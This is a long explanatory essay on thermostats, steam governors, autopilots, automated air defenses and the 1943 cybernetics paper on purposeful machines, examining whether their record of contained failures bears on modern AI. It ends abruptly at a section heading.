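# Thermostats, autopilots, trading algorithms and air-defense systems as earlier machine decision-makers

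## The argument that machines have made decisions before

Many machines act on the world without a person choosing each action. A thermostat switches a furnace on and off, an autopilot moves an aircraft's control surfaces, a trading program sends orders to an exchange, and some air-defense systems can launch missiles at whatever fits their stored description of a threat. Steam engines already had governors to hold their speed steady in the eighteenth century. Writers now cite such machines as precedents in debates about artificial intelligence. Some see present-day AI as a continuation of these older systems, and infer that experience with them, including their accidents, helps predict how AI will fail and how well people will cope. Others think AI is fundamentally different, in which case the older experience may be of little use or may even mislead.

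### Three machines and their parts

The household thermostat is the simplest case. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a textbook chapter, opens with an example in which the outside air stays at 50 °F and the thermostat is set to 55 °F until 6 a.m., when the setting rises to 65 °F. The room is now too cold, so the thermostat opens the gas valve, and the furnace heats the house faster than the house loses heat. The thermostat shuts the furnace off when the temperature rises a little above 65 °F and lights it again when the temperature falls a little below. This cycle repeats all day, and nobody in the house chooses the individual firings.

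An autopilot does something similar with more at stake. On approach, it receives a radio signal that marks the path down to the runway and moves the control surfaces to keep the aircraft on that path. According to Pearson, autopilots routinely fly this whole stretch, including the flare, when the nose comes up just before the wheels touch.

The third machine is a missile battery in automatic mode. The American Patriot system defends sites on land, and Aegis defends ships. Both have wartime modes in which the system, once a crew has activated it, engages any incoming threat that meets its parameters, with no further human action, according to *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force* by Scharre, who helped shape the Pentagon's policy on such weapons. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) counted at least 30 countries with such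 defenses. These defenses exist because some attacks leave a person too little time to respond.

In control engineering, a sensor measures some quantity, a controller turns the measurements into commands, and an actuator carries out those commands in the world. A set point is the value someone sets the controller to hold, such as 65 °F.

| Machine | Sensor | What the controller compares the reading with | Actuator |
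|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Thermometer in one room | Temperature on the dial | Gas valve and furnace |
| Autopilot on approach | Receiver for the landing signal | Path down to the runway | Control surfaces |
| Missile battery in automatic mode | Radar | Stored description of a threat | Interceptor missiles |

The missile battery fits a little awkwardly, since it has criteria to match but no value to maintain. All three systems have a policy, a broader term for the rule that maps what a system has observed to what it does next. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) quotes the field's standard textbook on learning "how to map situations to actions". The thermostat's policy can be stated in one sentence, but a modern AI system's policy is encoded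 in billions of numbers adjusted by training, and nobody can write it out.

Controllers also differ in whether they measure their own results. A timer that runs a boiler for two hours regardless of the room's temperature works in an open loop. A thermostat works in a closed loop, because the heat it calls for changes its next temperature reading.

A language-model agent has the same basic structure. It is a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more, with access to tools such as a web browser or a command line. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about these systems, defines agents as "LLMs calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model issues a command, reads the result and issues another. This similarity explains much of the appeal of comparing agents with thermostats.

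### Where the person stands

"Loop" also describes how people oversee a machine. A person is in the loop if the machine waits for approval before each action. A person is on the loop if the machine acts by itself while someone watches and can veto or halt it. If nobody can intervene, people are out of the loop. A Patriot crew can work in the loop, approving each shot, or switch to automatic mode and stay on the loop. A thermostat in an empty house runs with people out of the loop.

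The three positions describe the relationship between people and a machine, not how clever the machine is. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats an AI agent's autonomy as a decision by its designers, separate from its capability. Scharre and Horowitz make the same distinction for weapons, treating the person's relation to the machine, the machine's complexity, and the task as independent of one another. They compare a land mine with a toaster. Both run on a simple mechanical switch and leave people out of the loop once they are on, but the land mine is far more dangerous because of what its switch does.

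Approval of every action is also rarer than public discussion suggests. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that officials often cite an American policy requirement for a human in the loop that does not exist. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect such approval to become rubber-stamping in most settings, or to lose out to less safe competitors that skip it. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, would drop the vocabulary of loops, which helped with simpler, linear systems but is no longer useful now that systems are more complex. This objection is strong for a machine with hundreds of functions, because a person may approve some and never see the rest. The terms still work for a machine with one job, as long as one states which job they refer to.

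### The continuum argument

Set out as premises, the argument from these machines to modern AI runs as follows.

1. Thermostats, autopilots, trading programs and air-defense systems already make decisions.
2. Modern AI differs from them only in scope and generality.
3. When the earlier systems failed, people contained the failures.
4. So the record of the earlier systems is evidence that people can contain the failures of modern AI.

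Writers who press the continuity seldom defend all of this at once, and their opponents attack it at different points.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari rejects the claim that earlier machines made decisions. He told a London audience that AI is "the first tool in history that can make decisions by itself" and, according to Fortune (2023), contrasted it with the atom bomb, which could not decide to destroy Hiroshima. A Patriot battery in automatic mode is a harder case for him, because it fires at one radar track and leaves another alone without a person picking between them. Harari could reply that matching a track against a stored description is not deciding. This is a real dispute, and it goes back at least to a 1943 paper that classed target-seeking machines as purposeful. But the continuum argument does not depend on settling it. The argument concerns what happens when a machine does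 something wrong that nobody specifically chose, so it requires only that the machine's action depend on its measurements and not on a person's choice at the time.

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) makes a narrower version of Harari's denial. It says that trading algorithms "rigidly execute pre-programmed strategies", so any social behavior in a market full of them belongs to the firms that wrote the strategies. This is plausible as a claim about whom to credit or blame, but it weakens the argument less than it might seem to, because a strategy can belong wholly to a firm and still produce orders that the firm never foresaw.

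The terminology supports the claim that AI differs only in scope and generality. Scharre and Horowitz find no clear boundaries between "automatic", "automated", "autonomous" and "intelligent" systems. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, includes a scale of autonomy that runs from a system able to perform "a single automated task" to one that performs every task without oversight. IBM's *The evolution of AI agents*, a company explainer, classifies the thermostat as a "simple reflex" agent. Narayanan and Kapoor describe progress in computing as a ladder of generality, on which each rung reduces the programming effort that a new task requires. They are the most prominent advocates of treating AI as continuous with earlier technology and as something people can keep under control, but they usually compare it to electricity and the internet and explicitly leave military AI aside,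 so their case does not include the air-defense record.

Placing earlier machines and AI on the same scale does not show that methods for controlling the former would work on the latter. Opponents of the argument say, in effect, that AI is too different for the comparison to settle this. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) contrasts "traditional narrow trade-execution software" with AI agents that can devise new trading strategies and carry them out. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, disputes their comparison of AI to electricity. It argues that earlier technologies complemented human thought, whereas AI emulates it and can act on the world "with its mind". The reply also objects to arguing from continuity in general. Many past predictions of a break with history were wrong, but if that were enough to dismiss the next one, no change could ever be larger than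 all those before it. This objection is sound, and it limits what any record of past machines can establish. It does not show that AI is such a change, however, and the phrase "with its mind" assumes much of what is in dispute.

The conclusion depends on both the claim that AI is continuous with older machines and the claim that people contained those machines' failures. If AI is continuous with them but their failures went on for months and did great damage, the record would be evidence that AI is a cause for concern. The old failures may also have been contained very well because of features that AI lacks, in which case the good record would not carry over. A thermostat, for example, is easy to contain because its only possible actions are turning the heat on or off.

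The word "only" in the second premise is questionable because containing earlier failures may have depended on the machines' limited scope and generality. Scharre notes that militaries use their supervised autonomous defenses only to protect crewed vehicles and staffed sites against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. Any safety record those systems have comes from that restricted use. So the premise has to mean both that a thermostat and an AI agent belong on the same scale and that the methods people used to stop the earlier failures still work further along it.

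### Two senses of "difference in kind"

Disputes about whether AI differs from earlier machines in degree or in kind often confuse two questions. One is whether AI has a property that earlier machines lack altogether, which would be a structural difference in kind. The other is whether it has a property that stops the old methods of containing machines from working, which would be a practical difference in kind. Either can occur without the other, as examples from the older machines show.

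On a mechanical thermostat, a person set the temperature with a dial. Some thermostats now detect whether anyone is at home and learn from the pattern what temperature to aim for. Pearson therefore calls learning a set point an example of artificial intelligence. Scharre, who ranks machines by complexity, puts a learning thermostat in the top class, "autonomous", and self-driving cars one class lower, with the rule-based "automated" systems. The thermostat now makes a choice that a person used to make, but hardly anything has changed in practice, because the owner of a house that is too hot can still override the setting or turn the furnace off.

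An ordinary radar-homing missile flies at a radar that a person has selected, while the Harpy, an Israeli weapon, circles over a wide area and dives into any radar that meets its criteria. Scharre observes that the two may not differ radically in design, since their seekers may work the same way, though the Harpy stays in the air longer and most likely has a wider field of view. Yet these differences of degree remove the main safeguard on a homing missile, which is that a person judges a specific target before launch. The person who launches a Harpy does not know which radars it will strike.

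Critics of the continuum argument also make both structural and practical claims. The claim that AI acts on the world with a mind is structural. Harari makes a practical claim in Noema's *Hollywood Miscasts AI As The Terminator*. Asked whether companies could simply pull the plug on an AI that got out of hand, he answers, "Only on a very small scale". Practical claims bear directly on the conclusion about containment. A structural novelty such as a learned goal (an aim that training produced and nobody wrote down) matters to the argument to the extent that it makes failures harder to notice, stop or repair.

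### How to measure containment

"Contained" is vague, since a failure can be well contained in one respect and badly in another. A more definite account covers how long it took to notice that something was wrong, how long it took to stop it, how extensive the harm was, and whether other copies of the system were corrected.

The Pearson chapter describes a small domestic failure that does well on all of them. When one co-author renovated his kitchen, the new ovens were installed against a wall with the thermostat on its other side. Now, if dinner is in the oven on a cold day, the thermostat registers a warm house and his study gets cold. He notices within the evening and resets the thermostat, so the harm is a cold room. No other thermostat of the same model needs attention, because the fault comes from where his ovens were installed.

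A crew's ability to stop a missile battery is useful only if the crew learns of a malfunction in time. Scharre writes that a crew on the loop can shut down a malfunctioning system, but may not know about the malfunction until the system has engaged something it should not have. The crew may then stop it quickly, but too late for the people in the wrongly targeted aircraft.

Some safeguards can stop a system sooner because nobody has to understand the fault first. A circuit breaker, for example, is a separate mechanism that halts a system when it crosses a preset limit. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices. Automated trading is thought to have contributed to the crash, and new circuit breakers followed. But a breaker needs the right limit, and it reacts only to the quantity someone chose to monitor, so it will not stop a system that does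 harm while that quantity stays normal.

Correcting other copies is the measure people most easily forget, because the first failure may be over by the time it matters. If a hundred aircraft carry the same faulty software and one gets into trouble, the other ninety-nine have the fault too. Whether they also fail depends on how soon investigators find the cause, whether the manufacturer issues a fix, and whether every operator installs it before the same conditions recur.

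## How a feedback controller selects its action

Investigators can correct a machine's other copies only once they know how its measurements led to the harmful action. For the older controllers, an engineer can write out this process in full, often in a line of algebra. These controllers use negative feedback, measuring the difference between the actual state and the desired one and acting to reduce it.

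### Thermostat, governor, steering engine

Suppose the household thermostat, set to 65 °F, lights the furnace at 64 °F and shuts it off at 66 °F. Engineers call this two-degree range a dead band. Inside the band the furnace stays as it was, so whether it is on at 65 °F depends on which threshold the room temperature crossed last. The thermostat has to store that fact. Without the band, a draft that shifted the reading by a tenth of a degree could switch the furnace on and off repeatedly. A wider band makes the furnace switch less often but lets the temperature drift further from the setting.

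The furnace is always fully on or fully off, so the room never settles at 65 °F. A steam-engine governor can make small corrections. James Watt adapted it from windmills in the late 1780s to hold an engine's speed steady under a changing load. *Historical Introduction*, the opening chapter of a textbook on control theory, describes two heavy balls that rotate with the engine's shaft. If a mill disconnects some of its looms, the load drops and the engine speeds up. The balls swing outward and pull a lever that closes the throttle valve slightly, which reduces the steam and slows the engine. If the engine runs too slowly, the balls drop and the valve opens. One linkage both measures the speed and moves the valve. Engineers began to treat sensor, controller and actuator as separate only around 1900.

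Under a heavier load the engine needs more steam, so the governor must hold the valve further open. It can do this only while its balls hang lower, and they hang lower only while the engine runs slower. The engine therefore settles below its intended speed for as long as the heavy load lasts. According to Bissell's *A History of Automatic Control*, people at the time said that the governor could moderate the engine's speed but not regulate it.

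A servomechanism uses the same kind of feedback to follow a command that changes. An early example is the ship's steering engine, and J. McFarlane Gray patented one with feedback in 1866. Suppose the rudder is at zero and the helmsman turns the wheel to call for 10 degrees. The error is 10 degrees, so the engine moves the rudder. The error shrinks as the rudder turns, and the engine stops when the rudder reaches 10 degrees. If the helmsman keeps turning the wheel, the rudder follows slightly behind. The engine controls only the rudder angle, while the helmsman watches the compass and works out what angle the ship needs to hold its course.

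### Minorsky and the three-term law

A good helmsman eases or reverses the rudder before the ship reaches its course, so that it does not swing past. In 1922 the Russian-born engineer Nicolas Minorsky published an analysis of how a machine could do the same, which Bennett (1984) describes in detail in *Nicolas Minorsky and the Automatic Steering of Ships*. Minorsky argued that the helmsman's skill was a matter of timing, which mathematics could specify. In his patent, *Automatic steering device*, he even aimed for finer steering than a person could manage, since a helmsman does not notice a ship's angular acceleration.

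Engineers now call the result the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) law and write it as

$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

where *e* is the error (set point minus measured value), *u* is the controller's output, such as a rudder angle, and the three constants, called gains, set the strength of each term. Chemistry World's *Keeping everything under control* puts the terms in a sailor's language: how far the ship is off course, for how long, and how sharply it is turning.

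The proportional term applies rudder in proportion to the present error. By itself, it leaves a lasting error, as Watt's governor does. In a steady wind the ship needs constant rudder, but a proportional controller applies rudder only while the ship is off course. Minorsky calculated that the ship settles at an error of *W*/(*kK*ₚ), where *W* is the turning force of the wind and *k* is the turning force per degree of rudder. Doubling the gain *K*ₚ halves this error, but no finite gain removes it.

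The integral term adds up the error over time. As long as the ship stays off course, the total grows, and the rudder angle grows with it. The ship can settle on a steady course only at zero error, when the accumulated total supplies the rudder angle needed to counter the wind. James Clerk Maxwell had already described this remedy for engines in *On Governors* (1868). He reserved "governor" for a device that keeps adding resistance as long as the speed is too high, and called the others moderators. The Clerk Maxwell Foundation points out that Watt's flyball device is a moderator by that definition.

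The derivative term depends on how fast the error is changing. When the ship is swinging quickly back toward its course, this term reduces the rudder angle early, as the helmsman does. It does not correct the constant error caused by a steady wind, because that error is not changing.

Bennett credits Minorsky with analyzing the proportional, integral and derivative terms together, but notes that many nineteenth-century controllers had already used integral and derivative action. Minorsky left out the integral term in his 1923 sea trials on the battleship *New Mexico*. With only the proportional and derivative terms, the ship kept yawing about 2 degrees to either side. After he added a term for angular acceleration, the rudder never needed to move more than 2 or 3 degrees. The Navy still removed the equipment, because crews at sea strongly opposed automatic steering. In 1937 Minorsky claimed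 to have used the integral term in the trials, but the circuits he published show that he did not.

The integral term also has a cost. In the notation above, Minorsky's condition for the ship to settle is

$$(c + kK_d)\,K_p > J K_i$$

where *J* is the ship's inertia and *c* the water's resistance to turning. If the integral gain is too large for the damping available, the term that was supposed to cancel the wind makes the ship swing wider and wider. Minorsky also asked what happens when signals arrive late. A lag of *T* in the proportional signal reduces the damping, *c* + *kK*_d, by *kK*ₚ*T*, so the same lag does more harm in a controller with a higher gain.

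### How feedback fails when every part works

A controller that works in steps reads the error at each step, multiplies the reading by a gain *K*, and subtracts the result from the error. With *K* = 1.2 and an up-to-date reading, an error of 10 produces a correction of 12 and becomes −2. The next two corrections bring it to 0.4 and then −0.08, so the error shrinks toward zero even though each correction overshoots.

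Now let each reading be one step old and change nothing else. Suppose the error has stood at 10 for two steps. The old reading is 10, the correction is 12, and the error becomes −2 as before. At the next step, however, the controller is still working from the reading of 10. It subtracts another 12, and the error goes to −14. The whole run is

10, 10, −2, −14, −11.6, 5.2, 19.1, 12.9, −10.1, −25.5

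and the swings keep growing. Yet the sensor reports true values, the arithmetic is correct, and the actuator delivers exactly the correction that the controller calls for. A technician who tested each part separately would pass all of them.

The limits on *K* follow from a little algebra. With a fresh reading, each step multiplies the error by 1 − *K*, so the error dies away when *K* lies between 0 and 2. With the old reading, the rule is

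$$e_{n+1} = e_n - K e_{n-1}$$

To find out whether the error dies away, one looks for solutions in which every step multiplies it by the same factor *r*. This factor must satisfy *r*² − *r* + *K* = 0. When *K* is above 1/4, the two roots are complex numbers of size √*K*, so the error oscillates and its swings change by a factor of √*K* per step. The swings shrink only if *K* is below 1. At *K* = 1.2, they grow by about 10 percent per step.

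One step of delay therefore halves the usable range of *K*. A gain of *K* = 1 is ideal for a fresh reading because it removes the whole error at once, but with the old reading the error repeats the cycle 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0 forever.

A designer can avoid the swings by keeping *K* at or below 1/4, but correction is then slower. *New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems* (2009) proves for equations of this kind that such a gain is safe even if it varies from step to step, provided that no reading is more than one step old and a further technical condition holds. That guarantee is useful when a designer does not know the machine exactly, but it covers only a quarter of the range that would work if the gain and the delay were known and constant.

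Small errors in the assumed delay can also matter. *Stability analysis for a class of linear systems governed by difference equations* (2013) gives an example in which the present value is three quarters of the value one time unit ago, minus three quarters of the value two units ago. This system settles, but it becomes unstable if the longer delay grows from 2 units to about 2.31.

Real feedback loops always contain some delay, since heat takes time to reach a thermometer and a valve takes time to move. *Feedback for physicists* (Bechhoefer, 2005) treats delay as a generic feature of feedback that limits how much gain a designer can use. In the simulations of *Control Theory Tutorial*, a short lag makes a smoothly settling system oscillate a little before it settles, and a longer one destabilizes it. An open-loop boiler timer avoids this problem because it does not respond to temperature,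 which also means it cannot correct for a cold night.

### Maxwell's condition

Steam engineers called the problem hunting, in which an engine repeatedly swings above and below its proper speed. Maxwell described a governor, built by the engineer Fleeming Jenkin, that could be adjusted to correct the speed more and more quickly. Past a certain point, further adjustment caused "a dancing motion of the governor" and made the main shaft jerk. Maxwell remarked that inventors naturally focus on how a machine is designed to act and overlook the other motions it can have.

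His method was to ask what happens to a small disturbance. It can grow steadily, fade steadily, or oscillate with swings that grow or shrink, and a good governor permits only the kinds that die out. An oscillating disturbance has the form

$$e^{at}\cos(bt+\beta)$$

and fades if *a* is negative. This plays the same role as a factor below 1 in the step-by-step example. For Jenkin's governor, Maxwell's condition amounts to

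$$G < Y\left(\frac{F}{M}+\frac{Y}{B}\right)$$

Here *G* is the extra braking for each unit that the governor's moving piece travels, *Y* is the viscous resistance to that movement, and *F* is the strength of the governor's response to excess speed. *M* and *B* are the inertias of the engine and of the moving piece. If *Y* is zero, the right-hand side is zero, so a governor without friction is unstable however gently it brakes. Maxwell's remedy was to attach a weight to the moving piece and hang the weight in a thick liquid. The brake takes time to move, so the braking at any moment depends on past speeds, even though this machine has no old reading.

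*Historical Introduction* calls Maxwell's paper the first theoretical analysis of governors, though Bissell points out that the astronomer George Airy had already shown in 1840 that a feedback device for keeping a telescope on a star could become unstable. Maxwell went further by using the coefficients of a machine's equation to derive the correct conditions for it to settle, but only for equations up to the third degree. A combination of two governors that was already in use gave him a fifth-degree equation, for which he found two necessary conditions but could not show that they were sufficient. Edward Routh gave a general criterion in an essay that won a Cambridge prize in 1877, with Maxwell among the examiners. Adolf Hurwitz found an equivalent criterion in the 1890s, after a colleague brought him a turbine problem that involved a seventh-degree equation.

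Maxwell's theory covers small disturbances in a machine whose forces vary smoothly. His equations leave out joints that stick and then slip, which can also cause hunting.

### What is fixed, and what the machine selects

The thermostat, the governor and the steering engine each measure one quantity, compare it with one set point or command, and move one actuator according to a law that a designer wrote or built in. Minorsky's controller also uses the error's history and rate of change, but it still holds one course with one rudder. A thermostat cannot discover other ways to cool a room, such as opening a window.

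A feedback controller selects its action only in a limited sense. The reading determines which of several possible outputs occurs, but the machine does not predict and compare their results. If anyone did, it was the designer, when choosing the gains. *Historical Introduction* notes that all controller design implies a model of the system, whether or not the designer states it. A governor tuned for an engine with a heavy flywheel keeps the same settings after someone fits a lighter one. (Adaptive controllers, which adjust their own gains, are a partial exception.) The 1943 paper that called target-seeking machines purposeful was about loops of this sort.

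Training can produce the same simple rule. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, imagines a thermostat that receives a point whenever the room is within 2 degrees of 70 °F. It starts by switching the heater at random, and through trial and error it may arrive at "on below 70 °F, off otherwise". An engineer could still work out that rule by testing each temperature, because the rule has only one input and two outputs.

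A controller's narrowness also lets engineers analyze its failures in advance. An engineer who has the equation for a loop does not need to test every starting point. With *K* = 1.2 and a reading one step old, the swings grow whether the initial error is 0.001 or 10, until the actuator reaches its limit. The equation also shows how far a steady load will pull the machine off its set point and how much delay the loop can tolerate.

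Designers often built feedback controllers without analyzing them mathematically. The early theory had little immediate influence on the people who built governors, and the automatic steering that succeeded commercially was the Sperry Company's, not Minorsky's. Bennett recounts that one of Sperry's directors called the company's method of curbing a ship's swing an "unscientific dodge" that he had been unable to analyze mathematically. In 1937, Minorsky showed that the method was a form of acceleration control.

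A complete analysis of a loop establishes only how the measured quantity will behave. The thermostat on the other side of the wall from the new ovens would pass every test in this section, because its loop is stable and its reading returns to the set point, but the study still gets cold. An engineer could also have predicted that failure, but would have needed a plan of the house to do so.

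## The 1943 analysis of purposeful machines and its critics

According to the continuum argument, machines such as thermostats make decisions. Deciding seems to involve trying to bring something about, so anyone who accepts the argument has reason to ask whether these machines have purposes, even though an engineer can work out everything a thermostat's loop will do without asking. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow argued that some machines do have purposes, in the same sense that animals and people do. Their seven-page essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's unsuccessful wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, describes the essay as central to the foundation of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines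 and living things.

### Studying only inputs and outputs

The three men proposed to study any object through its outputs, which are the changes it produces in its surroundings, and its inputs, which are the outside events that change it. They deliberately left out the object's internal structure. They called this the behavioristic method and contrasted it with a functional method, which is mainly concerned with how a thing is organized inside.

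Their method allows one description to cover both a torpedo and a cat, which have little in common internally. Organisms consist largely of proteins and other complex molecules, and machines largely of metal. A television receiver of the time scanned its picture one point after another, at about 20 million points a second, whereas a human eye has about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods working at the same time. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, quotes a later paper in which Rosenblueth and Wiener said that different physical structures can give the same output for the same input.

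### The tree of divisions

Rosenblueth and colleagues define behavior as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. They then divide this broad class four times.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy for what it does? | Active: a target-seeking torpedo | Passive: a thrown object, a soaring bird |
| Does the behavior aim at a goal? | Purposeful: the torpedo again | Random: a roulette wheel |
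| Do signals from the goal correct the action while it goes on? | Feedback: a hand carrying a glass to the mouth | No feedback: a snake striking at a frog |
| Does the action anticipate where the target will be? | Predictive: a cat chasing a mouse | Not predictive: an amoeba following a source |

Critics found the most to attack in the second division. The paper calls behavior purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, which is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. For the torpedo, the goal would be hitting the ship.

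Not every machine counts as purposeful. A clock serves a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but it does not work toward a final condition. A gun can serve a purpose too, but someone can also fire it at random. The target-seeking torpedo is purposeful because steering toward a target is part of how it runs. Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that their definition is vague but defend the concept of purpose by appealing to voluntary action. A person who decides to drink from a glass chooses to bring it to the mouth, but does not choose which muscles contract or in what order.

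"Teleological" usually describes an explanation by ends or purposes. Many scientists distrusted such explanations because they seemed to let a future event cause a present one. Rosenblueth and colleagues restrict the word to purposeful behavior under negative feedback, which doesn't require a future cause. The torpedo, for example, turns in response to a signal it is receiving now. A snake's strike falls outside this class because it is over before nerve impulses could travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles. Yet the paper also says that all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feedback. Nahas suggests that "feedback" changes meaning here, so that a signal from the goal starts every purposeful act but continues to guide only the teleological ones. This reading fits the snake, which sees the frog before it strikes, but not the paper's example of a machine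 that someone sets to hit a lamp although it cannot detect light.

Rosenblueth and colleagues divide prediction into orders. A cat chasing a mouse runs toward where the mouse will be, which is first-order prediction because the cat has to foresee only one path. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, because the thrower has to foresee the stone's path as well, and shooting with a bow takes a higher order still. A bloodhound on a trail does not predict, since it can judge from the smell only how near the source is. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggest that people may differ from other mammals partly in how many orders of prediction they can manage.

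The paper does not mention thermostats. A thermostat with its furnace would presumably count as active, purposeful, guided by feedback and not predictive. But the term "final condition" fits it poorly, because the task of holding a room at 65 °F has no end.

### The patient with the glass of water

The comparison between machines and organisms also led to a medical hypothesis. A machine that steers toward a moving light may overshoot in wider and wider swings until it misses the light, much as the step-by-step controller did when its readings were late.

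Wiener asked Rosenblueth whether any illness had this effect on people. Rosenblueth answered at once that injury to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, often causes what doctors called purpose tremor. A patient with cerebellar disease shows no obvious disturbance at rest, but when he carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass approaches, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

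The paper reports no supporting measurements, only a resemblance, but the resemblance is specific. The patient's trouble appears during a purposeful act and takes the form that a badly damped feedback loop would produce. This is a reason to think that feedback is one ingredient of purpose, though not that it is the only one. An objection can therefore refute the paper's definition without refuting this weaker claim.

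### No difference in kind "so far"

Rosenblueth and colleagues concluded that the broad classes of behavior are the same in machines and organisms, and that no qualitative difference had appeared "so far". They did find narrower differences, such as that no known animal rolls on wheels and no machine in 1943 could write a Sanskrit-Mandarin dictionary. A robot animal built from metal and vacuum tubes could be faster and stronger than the original, but its learning and memory would be "quite rudimentary".

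"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" noted that no machine could yet write a Sanskrit-Mandarin dictionary, but presented this as a fact about the machines of 1943, not a permanent limit. A language model can now draft entries for such a dictionary, but under the paper's classification this would be one more narrow skill, not a new class of behavior.

The scheme supports the continuity of machines and organisms less than it first appears to, because the result depends partly on the questions in the tree. None of them concerns whether the object learns, where its goal came from or how many different goals it can pursue. If machines and organisms, or thermostats and modern AI, differed in kind in one of those respects, the tree would still put them on the same branches. Rosenblueth and colleagues came close to saying this when they described each division as an arbitrary choice of one interesting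 feature and noted that many other classifications were available.

### Taylor's objection and the pursuing car

Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, argued that the definition admitted too much. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, observed that even the definition of behavior is loose, since an object that stands still would count as behaving if things around it moved. The definition of a goal relies on the word "correlation", which the 1943 paper uses once and does not define. Taylor noted that in ordinary usage, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship.

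Almost anything that stops ends up in a definite relation to something else. Suppose a driver jumps out of a moving car, and the car runs on under its own power until it hits a tree. The car is active and ends in a definite spatial relation to the tree, so the definition seems to make hitting the tree its purpose.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same volume of the journal with a different car, one that follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behavior if mechanical sensors and controls steered it instead of a human driver. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks only a mind could make the pursuit purposeful, but it does not address the objection that the definition covers too many things.

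The example suggests that a better definition could consider what an object would do if its target moved or something pushed it off its path, as well as where it ended up. The pursuing car turns if the man turns, while the runaway car would have driven straight on if the tree had stood somewhere else. Later philosophers, including Ernest Nagel, developed this idea. On their view, a goal-directed system can reach its goal from various starting points and adjust when something interferes.

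Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* shows how hard it is to make the remedy work. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom from wherever someone pushes it, yet nobody thinks it has a goal. The 1943 classification would exclude the marble at the first division, because its energy comes from the push. But Rosenblueth and Wiener gave up this defense in their 1950 reply, where, according to Nahas, they allowed for passive purposes and gave a compass and a weighted roulette wheel as examples.

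Bedau works through six extra conditions meant to exclude such cases. One requires at least two independent variables to govern the system. A pendulum hanging from a rubber band meets this condition, because gravity acts on it while the local temperature changes the band's length. Another requires two independent restoring forces, and a pendulum with a steel bob over a magnet has them. Nagel proposed that the system's own structure must bring about the correction. A Watt governor stops regulating an engine's speed when someone unhitches it. But a marble also stops returning to the center when someone smashes the bowl, so this condition does not exclude it either.

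If marbles have goals, even very modest ones, then nearly every process counts as goal-directed and the term no longer distinguishes anything, as Nagel himself saw. Taylor's objection therefore holds against the 1943 definition and the repairs that Bedau considers. It does not apply to the weaker claim that feedback is one ingredient of purpose, because that claim does not imply that everything with feedback, or something like it, has a purpose.

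Rosenblueth and Wiener also complained that Taylor had offered no account of purpose himself. In a rejoinder, Taylor conceded this and proposed that purposeful behavior involves a desire and a belief. He used "belief" broadly enough that a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. A machine may seem capable of belief in this sense, and the computer scientist John McCarthy later attributed beliefs to thermostats.

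### Whose goal does a torpedo miss?

Hans Jonas, a philosopher who published a critique of cybernetics in 1953, argued that the torpedo has no goal of its own, so when it misses a ship, it misses our goal. He also objected to defining a goal as a "final condition", because every organism ends in death and the definition would make death the goal of life.

The argument about death refutes the definition as worded but not the idea of feedback, because an animal's feedback works to prevent death. Bedau describes how a mammal's kidneys and muscles keep the water content of its blood at about 90 percent. If a goal is defined as the condition that the corrections maintain, the goal here is that water content, not the death that follows when the corrections fail. This definition also fits the thermostat, which maintains a temperature and never reaches a final one.

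Jonas's argument about the torpedo is harder to answer. Rosenblueth and colleagues could reply that the torpedo would keep correcting its course even if everyone who had built and launched it were dead, so its aim does not depend on anyone still having that aim. Jonas could accept this and still say that nothing is at stake for the torpedo. Nahas similarly argues that artifacts get their purposes from the agents who make or use them. On this view, explaining an animal's purposes by comparing it to a machine reverses the order of explanation.

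Bedau thinks the marble is not goal-directed because its behavior has no value. He proposes that a system is goal-directed only if its behavior is good for something. Water is good for a plant, which can do better or worse, but the water flowing into a draining bathtub is not good for the vortex it sustains. A steam engine with a governor still qualifies, because its regulation benefits the engine's users. The machine can therefore be part of a goal-directed system without having any interests, which is close to what Jonas says of the torpedo. Bedau offers this only as a rough necessary condition, and he acknowledges that it may mean giving up a purely descriptive account of purpose.

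Jonas's objection holds if the definition is meant to capture what it is for a person or an animal to have a purpose. It does not refute the weaker claim that purposeful behavior requires feedback, because an animal can have something at stake and still need feedback to reach its goal.

Talking only about "our" goal also leaves some failures unexplained. To explain why the study got cold in the house where the thermostat shared a wall with the ovens, one has to mention both the condition the loop was maintaining and the one the owner wanted. Bedau objects that purely behavioral definitions assign a faulty system the wrong goal, meaning whatever state it in fact maintains. But someone trying to predict or stop the system needs to know that state. Wiener himself warned in 1960 that a machine's purpose might not be the one its users really desire.

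### Searching for what is not there

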